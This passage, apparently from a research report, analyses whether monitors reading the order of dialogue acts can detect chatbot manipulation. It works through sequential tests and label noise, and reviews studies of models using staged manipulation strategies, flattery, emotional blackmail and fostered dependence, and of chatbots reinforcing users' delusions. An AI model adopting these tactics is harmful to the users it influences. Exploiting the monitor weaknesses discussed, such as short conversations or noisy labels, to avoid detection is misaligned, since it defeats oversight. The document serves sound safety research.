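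Language models did poorly in the first careful tests. In *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, Qamar, Tong and Huang (2025) gave LLaMA-3.1-70B four examples, and it labelled 40% of Switchboard utterances correctly, against about 81% for much smaller networks trained on the data. They also asked language models which of the ten preceding utterances, if any, belonged to the same adjacency pair as the current one. In a sample of recorded meetings, GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer 14% of the time, while two untrained people averaged 79%. These models are now several generations old, but the adjacency-pair test is a good one because a sequence monitor has to identify which question a "yes" answers.

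Using act frequencies helped language models too. Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation*, had GPT-4o label 260 Switchboard utterances by answering questions arranged as a decision tree. The model's F1, weighted by how common each act is, rose from 0.48 to 0.61 with a tree that separated out the most common acts first, although that tree was also built with a more careful method.

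Results since then depend heavily on how fine the labels are. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a language model and a human labeller had a kappa of 0.53 with 51 classes and 0.88 after the researchers merged these into five. This was an easy test on 85 sentences, and the human used the model's prompt as a guide. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) applied 56 labels to memory and reasoning assessments at a hospital. Human labellers agreed on 71% of utterances, with a kappa of only 0.46. The best language model matched the final labels 48% of the time, and a small network trained on some patients reached 68% on the others. The language models usually recognised the general kind of act. For example, when they mislabelled an elaboration, they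 called it a plain statement in 74% of cases. All were open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

With simpler or purpose-built labels, language models come close to human labellers:

- GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.69 with human labels in *DigitalCoach* (2026), a study of people coaching others to use a computer. The human annotators had 0.79 among themselves.
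- In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), GPT-4o applied a new set of labels, with definitions and examples, and had kappas of 0.82 and 0.77 with two people. They had 0.84 with each other.
- A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters chose the most common human label for 73.9% of items in *Latent-IM* (2026), and for 90.5% of those on which all three annotators agreed. Much of its error was therefore on items that people also found hard.

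A model can agree with human coders and still label the same utterance differently when run again. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorted the talk in a game of deception into five kinds of act. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 72% of the time, as often as the coders agreed with each other. Gemini then labelled all 34,882 utterances three times, and the three labels were identical for only 40.9%. That works out at about 60% agreement between any two runs, which is low for what the paper calls high overall consistency.

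Such errors may be tolerable when the labels are only added up into totals, as they were in the study, because many of the errors cancel out. They do more damage to sequences, because a transition is right only if both of its labels are. If a tagger gets 70% of turns right and its errors are independent, it will label both turns in a pair correctly 49% of the time, and all eight turns of Ruth's conversation 6% of the time. With 90% accuracy, the figures are 81% and 43%. A monitor can reduce the problem by keeping the probability of each label instead of choosing one.

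### From telephone tags to influence moves

Even perfect Switchboard labels would be of little use for detecting manipulation. A labeller might tag the assistant's four turns to Ruth as an appreciation (the tag for remarks such as "I can imagine"), a yes-no question, an opinion, and an opinion followed by an offer. An adviser with no commission to earn might sympathise with Ruth, ask when she will need the money, remark that her friends have a point, and recommend a better easy-access account and offer to help her open it. His turns would get the same tags in the same order, so no model of the transitions between tags could tell the two conversations apart.

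The tags were designed for a different purpose, so this isn't a flaw in them. Stolcke and colleagues wanted categories that labellers could identify reliably and, because they were interested in speech recognition, favoured acts with distinctive wording. They say that the definitions are arbitrary for any task other than labelling. The acts that matter most in persuasion are also very rare in their data, with roughly 200 offers and commitments in 205,000 utterances. Transition probabilities from human telephone calls probably wouldn't apply to chatbots either. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (2025) found that the mix of acts in language models' replies differs significantly from the mix in human conversation.

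A monitor for manipulation needs labels for how each turn affects the user's decision. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) studies persuasion by language models in terms of functions such as conveying knowledge, building trust and signalling similarity. For Ruth's assistant, the list might include sympathising, getting agreement to a general value, casting doubt on other advisers, recommending a product and offering to carry out the purchase. The user's turns need labels too, such as a clear yes, a hedged yes, a block or a stall. Questions and answers should stay on the list, since the monitor also has to track what the user agreed to.

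Labels like these require more judgement, so people agree on them less. In the hospital study, kappa was 0.86 for negative answers but 0.20 for utterances that defend or explain something. One remedy is to break a label into simple statements that are true or false of an utterance. For turn 6, these might be that it mentions the user's friends, that it questions what they know, and that it gives no evidence. *EduBehaviors* (2026) did this for classroom talk, and every language model it tried gave better final labels this way than by direct prompting. But the models agreed only moderately on the statements, with a median of 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa.

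The choice of labels also affects how much a monitor must rely on the order of acts. If turn 6 is labelled "undermines trust in friends", the label already contains most of the verdict, and a monitor that only counts such labels may flag the conversation. With a more neutral label, such as "comments on other people's advice", the count would mean little, and any evidence of manipulation would have to come from where the comment occurs in the conversation.

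## When does the order of turns carry information that the turns alone do not?

The amount of evidence in the order of acts depends on how manipulative conversations differ from harmless ones. An invented example with two neutral labels, "reassures" and "advises", is small enough to work out by hand.

### Two acts, equally common everywhere

Suppose that each of an assistant's turns either reassures the user or gives advice, and that in the long run each act makes up half of its turns in both benign and manipulative conversations. In benign conversations, the assistant repeats its previous act with probability 0.5, so each act is independent of the one before. In manipulative conversations, it repeats its previous act with probability 0.8, so it tends to reassure for several turns and then advise for several turns.

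A conversation with four reassuring turns followed by four turns of advice has the same label counts as an eight-turn conversation that alternates between the two. Counting labels therefore can't distinguish them. Neither can the label of a single turn, because a randomly chosen turn has a 50% chance of being advice in either conversation.

But the transitions differ. A transition's likelihood ratio is its probability if the conversation is manipulative divided by its probability if the conversation is benign, which is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for a repeat and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for a change. A monitor can add the logarithms of these ratios instead of multiplying the ratios, so each repeat adds ln 1.6 = 0.470 nats and each change adds ln 0.4 = −0.916 nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 2.7.

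Four reassuring turns followed by four of advice contain six repeats and one change, which total 1.90 nats, so that sequence is 6.7 times as likely in a manipulative conversation as in a benign one. The alternating sequence has seven changes, which total −6.41 nats, so it is about 610 times as likely in a benign conversation.

In a manipulative conversation, the average gain per transition is:

0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193 nats

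In a benign conversation the total falls by an average of 0.223 nats per transition.

Counts carry a little information because long runs tend to make one act dominate a short conversation. All eight turns are the same act in 21% of manipulative conversations (0.8⁷) and in 0.8% of benign ones (0.5⁷). In longer conversations, the evidence from counts levels off at about 0.8 nats in total, roughly what four transitions provide, while the evidence from transitions keeps growing.

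### When to raise the alarm

A monitor that adds up evidence turn by turn needs a rule for when to stop. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, supplied the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks a target rate of false alarms, α, and of misses, β, and these set two thresholds for the running total:

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α))

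With target error rates of 1% for false alarms and 5% for misses, the upper threshold is ln(95), or 4.55, and the lower is ln(0.05 / 0.99), or −2.99. The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches the upper threshold, clears the conversation if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise reads the next turn.

The upper threshold limits the false-alarm rate because any sequence that reaches it is at least 95 times as likely in a manipulative conversation as in a benign one. If 95% of manipulative conversations reach it, at most 1% of benign conversations do. A large share of the alarms could still be false, because manipulation is rare.

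At 0.193 nats per transition, the total reaches 4.55 after roughly 24 transitions, or 25 of the assistant's turns. The formula for average length in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* also accounts for conversations that the monitor wrongly clears, and gives about 22 transitions for manipulative conversations and 13 for benign ones. A fixed-length test would need 40 transitions to meet both targets. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same thresholds to check whether an AI agent has become less reliable, where a shorter test saves money because each trial has to be paid for. For a monitor, the main benefit of a shorter test is that the user has had less time to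 act on bad advice.

Even so, 25 turns is a long conversation, and Ruth's assistant took only four. Its three transitions can add at most 1.41 nats. Even an assistant that used the same act every turn would have to repeat it ten times to reach the threshold. Order alone could therefore detect manipulation in a conversation as short as Ruth's only if manipulative and benign conversations differed much more sharply than in this example.

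The test also assumes that the monitor knows both repeat rates. If an assistant manipulated with a repeat rate of 0.65 instead of 0.8, the running total would fall by an average of 0.015 nats per transition, so the monitor would clear it more often than not. The formula for average length requires independent observations. They are independent here, because whether one turn repeats the last doesn't affect whether the next one will. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that in more realistic models the limits on error rates still hold but the length formula does not.

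### Wrong labels

The calculation so far assumes perfect labels. Suppose instead that each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. That rate is plausible, since Stolcke and colleagues' tagger got 29% of labels wrong, though it had 42 to choose from.

With two acts, a repeat still looks like a repeat if both labels are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so with probability 0.68. A change looks like a repeat with probability 0.32. The observed repeat rate in manipulative conversations is therefore:

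0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608

In benign conversations it stays at 0.5. The evidence from each adjacent pair is now:

0.608 × ln(0.608 / 0.5) + 0.392 × ln(0.392 / 0.5) = 0.0235 nats

That is about an eighth of the original 0.193. Each transition depends on two labels, so labeling errors cut the excess of repeats over chance from 0.30 to 0.108, and the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of that excess.

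| Labels that are wrong | Observed repeat rate | Nats per transition | Transitions needed to reach 4.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.193 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.076 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.024 | 194 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.005 | about 990 |

The monitor also has to account for errors in the labels. If it still added 0.470 nats for a repeat and subtracted 0.916 for a change, its total in manipulative conversations would fall by an average of 0.073 nats per transition. It would then classify most of these conversations as non-manipulative, even though the labels still contain evidence of manipulation.

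A monitor that looks only at adjacent pairs misses some of the evidence in the noisy labels. A single "advises" in the middle of a long run of "reassures" is quite likely to be a mistake, but such a monitor treats it as two changes. A hidden Markov model, which treats the true acts as unseen states, can discount it. Zuk, Kanter and Domany, in *The Entropy of a Binary Hidden Markov Process*, analyse this set-up, a two-state chain with random label errors, and note that uncertainty about the next label falls as one reads more of the earlier ones. Ordentlich (2016), in *Novel Lower Bounds on the Entropy Rate of Binary Hidden Markov Processes*, called an exact formula for the limit of this uncertainty a long-standing open problem, but numerical methods can approximate it as closely as needed. In this example, the evidence per label is 0.0235 nats using one previous label, 0.0273 using two, and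 about 0.028 using all of them. An ideal hidden-state model would therefore still need about 160 transitions.

### When counting is enough

Now suppose that no turn depends on the one before, but that the assistant gives advice in 80% of its turns in manipulative conversations and 50% in benign ones. Each turn of advice adds 0.470 nats of evidence for manipulation, and each reassuring turn subtracts 0.916. The average gain in manipulative conversations is again 0.193 nats, this time per turn. Shuffling the turns can't change the total, so a monitor that only counts each kind of turn does as well as any sequence model.

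Labeling errors also weaken counting less. If 20% of labels are wrong, the observed share of advice in manipulative conversations falls from 0.80 to 0.68, which leaves 0.066 nats of evidence per turn, about a third of the value without errors. The monitor would need 69 turns to reach the threshold, compared with 194 transitions when the evidence was in the order. A monitor with a mediocre tagger should therefore be able to use differences in frequency much sooner than differences in order.

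When 80% of turns are advice, two neighbouring turns match 68% of the time by chance alone (0.64 + 0.04), compared with 50% in benign conversations. A monitor that tracked only repeats would therefore detect some manipulation, and its designers might wrongly conclude that the sequence mattered, when the difference comes from the share of turns that are advice.

### When one previous turn is enough

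Advice is harmless when a user has just asked for it, but more suspect when the user has only disclosed distress. Suppose users make requests in half their turns and disclose distress in the other half. A benign assistant advises after 80% of requests and 20% of disclosures, and otherwise sympathises. A manipulative one advises after 50% of each.

Advice makes up half the assistant's turns whether or not it is manipulative, so counting advice turns can't distinguish the two cases. But a manipulative assistant is 2.5 times as likely as a non-manipulative one to give advice after a disclosure (0.5 / 0.2), and 0.625 times as likely to give it after a request (0.5 / 0.8). For sympathy, the two ratios are swapped. Each exchange with the manipulative assistant adds 0.223 nats of evidence on average, so the total reaches the threshold after about 20 exchanges.

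A context-aware turn classifier that reads one previous turn can collect all of this evidence. The monitor can then add up the classifier's scores, because the order of the exchanges does not matter. A shuffle test could mislead here, since shuffling individual turns would separate each reply from the message it answers, and accuracy would collapse. Shuffling whole exchanges would leave accuracy unchanged, which would show that the monitor needs only message-reply pairs.

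Ruth's conversation doesn't fit this pattern. The assistant recommends the fund right after she asks what to do, so a classifier with one turn of context would find only a request followed by advice.

### Conversations that differ throughout

The most serious statistical error is pooling conversations that differ from one another. Suppose that half of a bank's customers want practical help, and the assistant gives them advice in 80% of its turns and reassurance in the rest. The other half mostly want to talk, and it gives them advice in only 20%. Within each conversation, every turn is independent of the last. In the pooled data, half of all turns are advice, but the next turn is advice 68% of the time after advice and 32% of the time after reassurance. Advice seems to lead to more advice, but only because a turn with advice is a sign that the customer is probably one of those who want practical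 help.

This could cause serious errors in the monitor from the first example, which uses a repeat rate of 0.5 for benign conversations. These conversations are all harmless, but their repeat rate is 0.68, so the monitor's total would rise by an average of 0.026 nats per transition. If the conversations went on long enough, the monitor would flag roughly half of them, despite its 1% target.

Economists met the same problem in employment data. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes true state dependence, in which an event changes the chance of its happening again, from spurious state dependence, in which people only differ in how prone they are to it. He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls. If people draw from urns with different mixtures and put each ball back, those who have drawn red before are more likely to draw red again, but only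 because of which urn they have. If everyone starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls, drawing red itself makes another red more likely. Heckman found that past work did affect current work among married women past their childbearing years, but that methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect.

The length of turns can also make one turn appear to influence the next. Earlier studies reported that people copy each other's style, so that a lawyer, for example, is more likely to use an article if the judge has just used one. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) re-examined 51,498 utterances from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from discussions between Wikipedia editors. Much of the apparent copying came from length, because long utterances tend to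 get long replies, and long replies contain more words of every type. After controlling for length, the link for impersonal pronouns in lawyers' replies to judges shrank by a factor of 6.7, and in judges' replies to lawyers the link practically vanished for five of the eight types of word. Length could also make labels for influence appear linked across turns, because a long reply has more room for reassurance, advice and doubt about friends.

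### Testing for real dependence

The simplest test is to count how often an act follows itself, then shuffle the turns within each conversation and count again. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large the count would be if order didn't matter. Shuffling leaves the bank's customers with the same 68% repeat rate, so the apparent dependence between their turns comes from differences between conversations. In the first example, shuffling long manipulative conversations would cut the repeat rate from 80% to about 50%.

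Gao and colleagues used this approach to check whether speakers match the length of each other's turns. Shuffling the replies within each dialogue weakened the link significantly in both collections, so some of the matching was real. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (2011), which studies film dialogue, shuffled each character's lines while keeping the speakers alternating. It also compared each line with the reply right after it and with a later reply by the same character. Style copying was always weaker in the later reply, so the topic of conversation could not explain all of it.

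What to shuffle depends on the question. For example, *A Discriminative Acoustic-Prosodic Approach for Measuring Local Entrainment* (2018) cut each speaker's turns into thirds and paired one speaker's thirds with non-matching thirds from the other. This breaks the link between speakers but keeps most of each speaker's own pattern.

The alternative to shuffling is a regression that predicts each act from the previous one and gives every conversation its own baseline, as Heckman recommends for individual workers. But in short conversations, this regression underestimates how much each act depends on the previous one. If an assistant's eight turns contain four pieces of advice in random order, the turn after a piece of advice is also advice 43% of the time (3/7), because three of the other seven turns are advice. An analyst who expected 50% would miss some real dependence.

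Shuffling corrects for this automatically. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, prove that for sequences of hits and misses, only tests based on shuffling have exactly the intended false-positive rate whatever the player's underlying hit rate. They apply the method to data on 26 basketball shooters to look for hot streaks. The evidence against randomness held up for only one shooter, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. The experiments were too small to detect realistic amounts of streakiness in the others.

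A single chatbot conversation provides even less data. Four reassurances and four pieces of advice can be arranged in 70 orders. The two with the most repeats put all the reassurances first or all the advice first, and one of these would come up by chance 2.9% of the time. Analysts therefore have to combine results from many conversations, while still shuffling each one separately.

They can also do this as conversations arrive. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) describes a test whose null hypothesis is that each sequence has its own constant rate, and whose alternative is that each event depends on the one before it. In simulations with 20 to 200 sequences of 15 observations, the evidence against the null vanished quickly when the null was true and grew quickly when it was false.

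None of these tests shows that dependence is a sign of manipulation, because benign conversations may have just as much of it. Analysts need to run the tests on both manipulative and benign conversations and compare the results.

Shuffling also can't distinguish a turn that affects the next from a gradual change in the conversation. Heckman illustrates this with another urn, in which someone randomly swaps some of the balls after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then help predict the next one, though they have no effect on it. A conversation that starts with worries and moves on to money will likewise have reassurance bunched at the beginning and advice at the end. Standard software can check for such changes. The R package *LagSequential*, for example, tests whether transition rates stay the same over time and across groups.

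A gradual shift from sympathy to a sales pitch could itself help a monitor identify manipulative assistants, whether or not each turn led to the next, if honest assistants didn't make the same shift. But honest conversations may well move in the same direction, because customers who bring a money worry to their bank often want to leave with a plan.

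## Do language models' manipulative moves follow an order?

A sequence monitor is useful only if real models' manipulative moves follow a regular order that differs from the order of harmless assistants' moves. Few studies have looked for such an order, and most of those measured something related, such as human-like behaviour or support for delusions, rather than manipulation itself.

### Framing first, pressure last

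The most direct evidence comes from CogManip, the benchmark in which Yue and colleagues scored dialogues on 15 manipulation strategies. It has 1,000 scenarios, 200 each on emotional support, unclear rules, public controversies, purchases and life planning. Thirteen models played the assistant in every scenario and GPT-4o played the user, producing 13,000 dialogues of four exchanges each.

The strategies peaked at different points in the dialogues. Early on, models were more likely to play down a risk by redefining it, agree with the user's mistaken beliefs, or blame an outside problem on the user's own sensitivity. Fabricated facts and false claims of authority were most common midway, as was "feint and bait", in which the assistant concedes a minor point to lower the user's guard. Emotional blackmail and attempts to make the user dependent on the assistant came mainly towards the end. Yue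 and colleagues conclude that models first control how the user defines the issue, then shape what the user believes about it, and finally apply emotional pressure. Ruth's assistant would fit the first stage, since it got her to treat the decision as one about her family's security before it mentioned a product.

The strength of this pattern is hard to judge because the paper shows it in a graph and gives no figures for each exchange. The three-stage account also omits the three most frequent strategies. Excessive flattery or empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality each averaged more than 3 points out of 10. Fabrication, false authority, and feint and bait each averaged less than 1, so the evidence for the middle stage comes from much rarer behaviour.

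The experiment's design may also have produced some of the order. Yue and colleagues gave the assistant a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before every reply, it had to write down whether its last strategy had worked and which approach it would use next. A model that follows such instructions will probably change tactics as the conversation goes on, whereas a deployed assistant with only a sales target might not. The simulated user was also instructed to have a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness, while a real person might have left before the emotional blackmail began.

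Some strategies' definitions also make them more likely to be identified in later exchanges. One sign of fostering dependence is withholding a concrete solution for at least two consecutive exchanges, so that sign can't be present after only one. Feint and bait usually takes several exchanges, because the assistant typically softens its tone and builds trust before pushing the hidden goal. But the definitions can't fully explain the order, since playing down a risk came early even though one way to do it is to avoid a clear answer for two consecutive exchanges.

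GPT-4o was also the judge, and it listed the strategies in each exchange before giving overall scores. It was told that a strategy might begin in the first exchange and finish in the third, which may have made it more likely to find plans that unfold over time. Yue and colleagues compared its scores with people's on 1,680 dialogues and found a modest correlation of 0.459, after adjusting for how harshly each person scored. The correlation is for total scores, so it doesn't show whether the judge assigned strategies to the right exchanges.

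Yue and colleagues report no shuffle test or other null comparison. This matters less in one respect, because all the dialogues have four exchanges. If each dialogue had its own constant rate for a strategy, the combined curve would be flat, so a peak in the middle reflects timing, provided the labels are right.

But the curves do not show that any single conversation goes through the three stages. Suppose half the dialogues contain only a played-down risk in the first exchange, and the other half contain only emotional blackmail in the fourth. The combined curves would show framing followed by pressure, although no dialogue contained both. To test whether the stages occur together, one would have to count how often framing comes before pressure within the same dialogue, then compare that with the count after shuffling the exchanges.

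A monitor also needs data on how harmless assistants behave, and Yue and colleagues already have some. They reran the scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 under two other kinds of instruction. One asked for objectivity and respect for the user's autonomy, and the other pushed the assistant to secure a particular outcome. With DeepSeek, the average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points under the first and rose by 0.36 under the second, while the score for dependence fell by 1.41 and rose by 0.70. The paper reports these changes only for whole dialogues. Breaking the 4,000 extra dialogues down by exchange would show whether an assistant told to be objective and respect autonomy also starts by defining the issue and becomes more emotional later.

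### Why a behaviour may first appear late

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) studies how human-like behaviour develops over a conversation. Its benchmark, AnthroBench, covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claiming to be a person, claiming to have a body, expressing feelings or other internal states, and building a relationship with the user. Some of these behaviours could make a user easier to influence, but they aren't manipulation in themselves, since none requires a hidden purpose. Saying "I", for example, is mostly harmless, and empathy is often welcome.

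The study tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Each had 960 conversations of five exchanges with a simulated user, also played by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three other language models labelled the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. (Only first-person pronouns were simple enough to count directly.)

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a reason to test models over several turns, and rightly so, because a test that stopped after one reply would miss many cases. But it is not evidence that the behaviours build up. If a behaviour has the same probability, *p*, in every reply, the share of its first appearances that fall in the first of five exchanges is:

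p / (1 − (1 − p)⁵)

For a very rare behaviour, this is close to one fifth, so about 80% of first appearances would come later even if nothing about the conversation changed.

| Probability of the behaviour in each reply | First appearances after the first exchange |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 48% |

Any behaviour with a constant probability below about 48% would meet the "at least half" standard. In the study, only two behaviours, first-person pronouns and validating the user's feelings, appeared in more than half of the replies of all four models. Most of the other twelve should therefore have met the standard by chance, but only nine behaviours did. If anything, the behaviours came earlier than a constant rate would predict, probably because the researchers wrote the opening messages to elicit them, with questions such as "What was your favourite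 thing to do as a child?"

The study's analysis of transitions is better evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the probability of each category of behaviour following a given category in the previous reply with its probability following any reply. For all four categories, human-like behaviour in one reply made such behaviour more likely in the next. The effect was strongest for claims to have feelings or a body, which were relatively rare. The paper suggests that such a claim may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation.

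That may be true, but the opening messages could also explain the effect. A quarter of them targeted each category, and a conversation that opens with a question about childhood may keep prompting claims about having a body, so differences between conversations could look like transitions between behaviours. An opening that asks for a behaviour stands out more when that behaviour is rare overall. Shuffling the replies within each conversation would show how much of the effect remains once their order is removed.

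### What follows a declaration of love

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations donated by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the users belonged to a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed they had invented faster-than-light travel or brought the chatbot to life. Where the logs identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that the chatbots had hidden instructions, so the study is about harmful influence rather than manipulation in the strict sense.

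The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot implying that it is sentient. Gemini 3 Flash read each message, together with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. Most codes required a score of seven to count as a match, and the rest required nine.

To find out what follows what, Moore and colleagues took every message with a given code and checked whether a second code occurred at least once in the next three messages. They compared the result with the rate they would expect if the second code were scattered at random. If a share *p* of messages has the code, the chance that at least one of three does is:

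1 − (1 − p)³

According to the text, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The graph's caption calls these figures odds ratios, which must be right. About 22% of chatbot messages express romantic interest, going by the published counts, so the baseline chance that at least one of three messages does so is about 52%. Multiplying that by 7.4 would give a probability above 100%.

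An odds ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying odds of 52 to 48 by 7.4 gives about 8 to 1, or 89%. So the chance of romantic interest from the chatbot rose from 52% to 89%, a factor of 1.7. For sentience, it rose from 56% to about 83%, a factor of 1.5. (If the baseline counted users' messages too, the figures would be 31% to 77% and 34% to 67%.) These increases are still large, but they would be much less useful for monitoring than "7.4 times" implies.

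The baseline is itself doubtful. It assumes that messages with the same code are scattered at random, but they tend to cluster, so it overstates how many three-message windows contain one, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. Also, usually only two of the three messages after a user's message are the chatbot's. Both problems make the increase look smaller than it was.

However, the baseline pools all 19 users, two of whom account for 48% of the messages. Romantic replies make up 22% of chatbot messages overall but only 9% for the average user, so they are concentrated in the longer logs. In a continuing romance, both sides send romantic messages often, so each one will tend to have others close by. One check would be to look at the three messages before the user's declaration. If the chatbot's replies were just as romantic there, the declaration made little difference.

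Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. On 560 messages, Gemini's labels had a kappa of 0.566 with the majority view of three people, compared with 0.613 among the people themselves. Half of these messages were chosen from those Gemini had already flagged. On the other half, chosen at random, kappa was 0.448 and only 39% of Gemini's positive labels were correct. Agreement was higher for the romantic interest and sentience codes, with kappas of 0.90 for romantic chatbot messages, 0.89 for claims of sentience and 0.60 for romantic user messages, though each figure comes from only 20 messages. Because Gemini's input included the preceding messages, a user's declaration of love may have made it more likely to label the reply as romantic.

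Several other figures in the paper disagree with one another:

- All 19 users expressed romantic interest according to one passage, and 15 according to another.
- After users' violent messages, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases according to the text. A caption puts this at 33%, and gives 17% as the share in which they discouraged it.
- Signs of sycophancy appear in more than 80% of chatbot messages in the introduction, but in more than 70% in a caption.
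- For chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the kappa between Gemini and people is 0.08 in the text and 0.25 in a table.

None of these discrepancies undermines the finding about romantic messages, but they are a reason to treat the paper's exact figures as approximate.

After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages at a similar point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic. Either way, a monitor that counted romantic messages or measured conversation length would capture some of this pattern without using order.

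The sample has no harmless conversations for comparison. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they don't claim that their codes distinguish delusional conversations from others. The same transitions might well appear in conversations between companion chatbots and affectionate users who come to no harm.

### How long influence lasts

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed the same 19 users' logs with a sequence model. They used a single label for whether a message endorses a delusion, which applied to 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots'. The model predicts each new message's label from all the earlier ones. Each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages from both the same party and the other party more likely to do so, and this effect fades at a constant rate. The effects of users and chatbots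 on themselves and on each other make four kinds of influence, each with its own strength and half-life.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in messages by the party influenced | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

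The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so the chatbot's average influence on itself, 1.09, corresponds to tripling the odds that its next message endorses a delusion.

Users had a strong effect on the chatbots, but it was largely gone after a reply or two. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbots most strongly affected their own later replies, and one that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbots' influence on users from their statistical model, it fitted the logs significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed their users.

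"Influence" here means that earlier messages help predict later ones. Economists call this Granger causality, and Mehta and colleagues stress that it does not show that one message causes another. An experiment could give stronger evidence of cause, but it would require deliberately drawing people into delusions.

The model gives each user a separate baseline, which deals with one weakness of the transition counts. It does not give each conversation one, so differences between conversations may still look like the chatbot's influence on itself. Labelling errors could look like this too. The labelling model was again given each message with the three before it, so a mistake in one label may make a mistake in the next more likely. Mehta and colleagues' analysis treats the labels as error-free, though about a quarter of the positive labels for chatbot messages and a third of those for user messages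 were wrong when checked against people's judgements.

With a single label, this model adds only the recency of each message to a simple count. A monitor could get much the same information from a running total that gives older messages less weight. With a half-life of about 2.5 messages, a quarter of the chatbot's influence on its own later messages would remain after five further messages, and about 6% after ten. This suggests that a fairly short window would be enough to monitor for this kind of harm. But the single-label model can't be used to tell whether one type of move prepares the way for another, as the question about Ruth's family prepared the way for the fund.

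Mehta and colleagues also recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it produces one. A monitor could similarly raise an alarm only if the harmful behavior continues over the next few replies.

### Scams and farewells

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) comes closer to examining deliberate manipulation. It simulates scam conversations in Chinese and English, groups the attacker's strategies and the defender's responses into families, and estimates how likely each response family is to follow each attack family.

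The general pattern was similar in Chinese and English, but the mix of responses to the same kind of attack differed substantially, even for basic scam tactics. A monitor that learned its transition probabilities from English conversations might therefore misjudge Chinese ones.

These transitions run from a scammer's move to the target's reaction, so they can't show that a scammer's own moves follow an order. A context-aware turn classifier that reads one earlier message would have the same information. To learn whether scammers adapt, one would have to track the move, the target's response and the scammer's next move. Salespeople in Huma's recordings went ahead after a clear yes and held back after a "Possibly", and a scammer might make the same distinction.

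Companion apps may be another case in which the previous message matters most. Moore and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian De Freitas and two co-authors, who found that these apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when users try to end a conversation. A request to stay a little longer could be innocent in the middle of a chat but is more suspect right after a goodbye. A monitor would need to read the goodbye to tell the difference, but probably nothing before it.

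### Order without manipulation

Ordinary chatbots also have strong habits from one turn to the next. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise ten supportive moves, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice. They applied the classifiers to 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or Llama-2-70B, and to 50 support conversations between people.

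When a human supporter made one of these moves, they repeated it in their next turn 27% of the time. Chatbots did so between 50% and 56% of the time. Frequency explains some of this gap, since the chatbots gave advice in 64–89% of their turns. Zhan and colleagues therefore also checked how often a move appeared when the previous turn had *not* contained it. Whether the previous turn contained the move made little difference for people but a large difference for chatbots, so frequency doesn't explain the whole gap.

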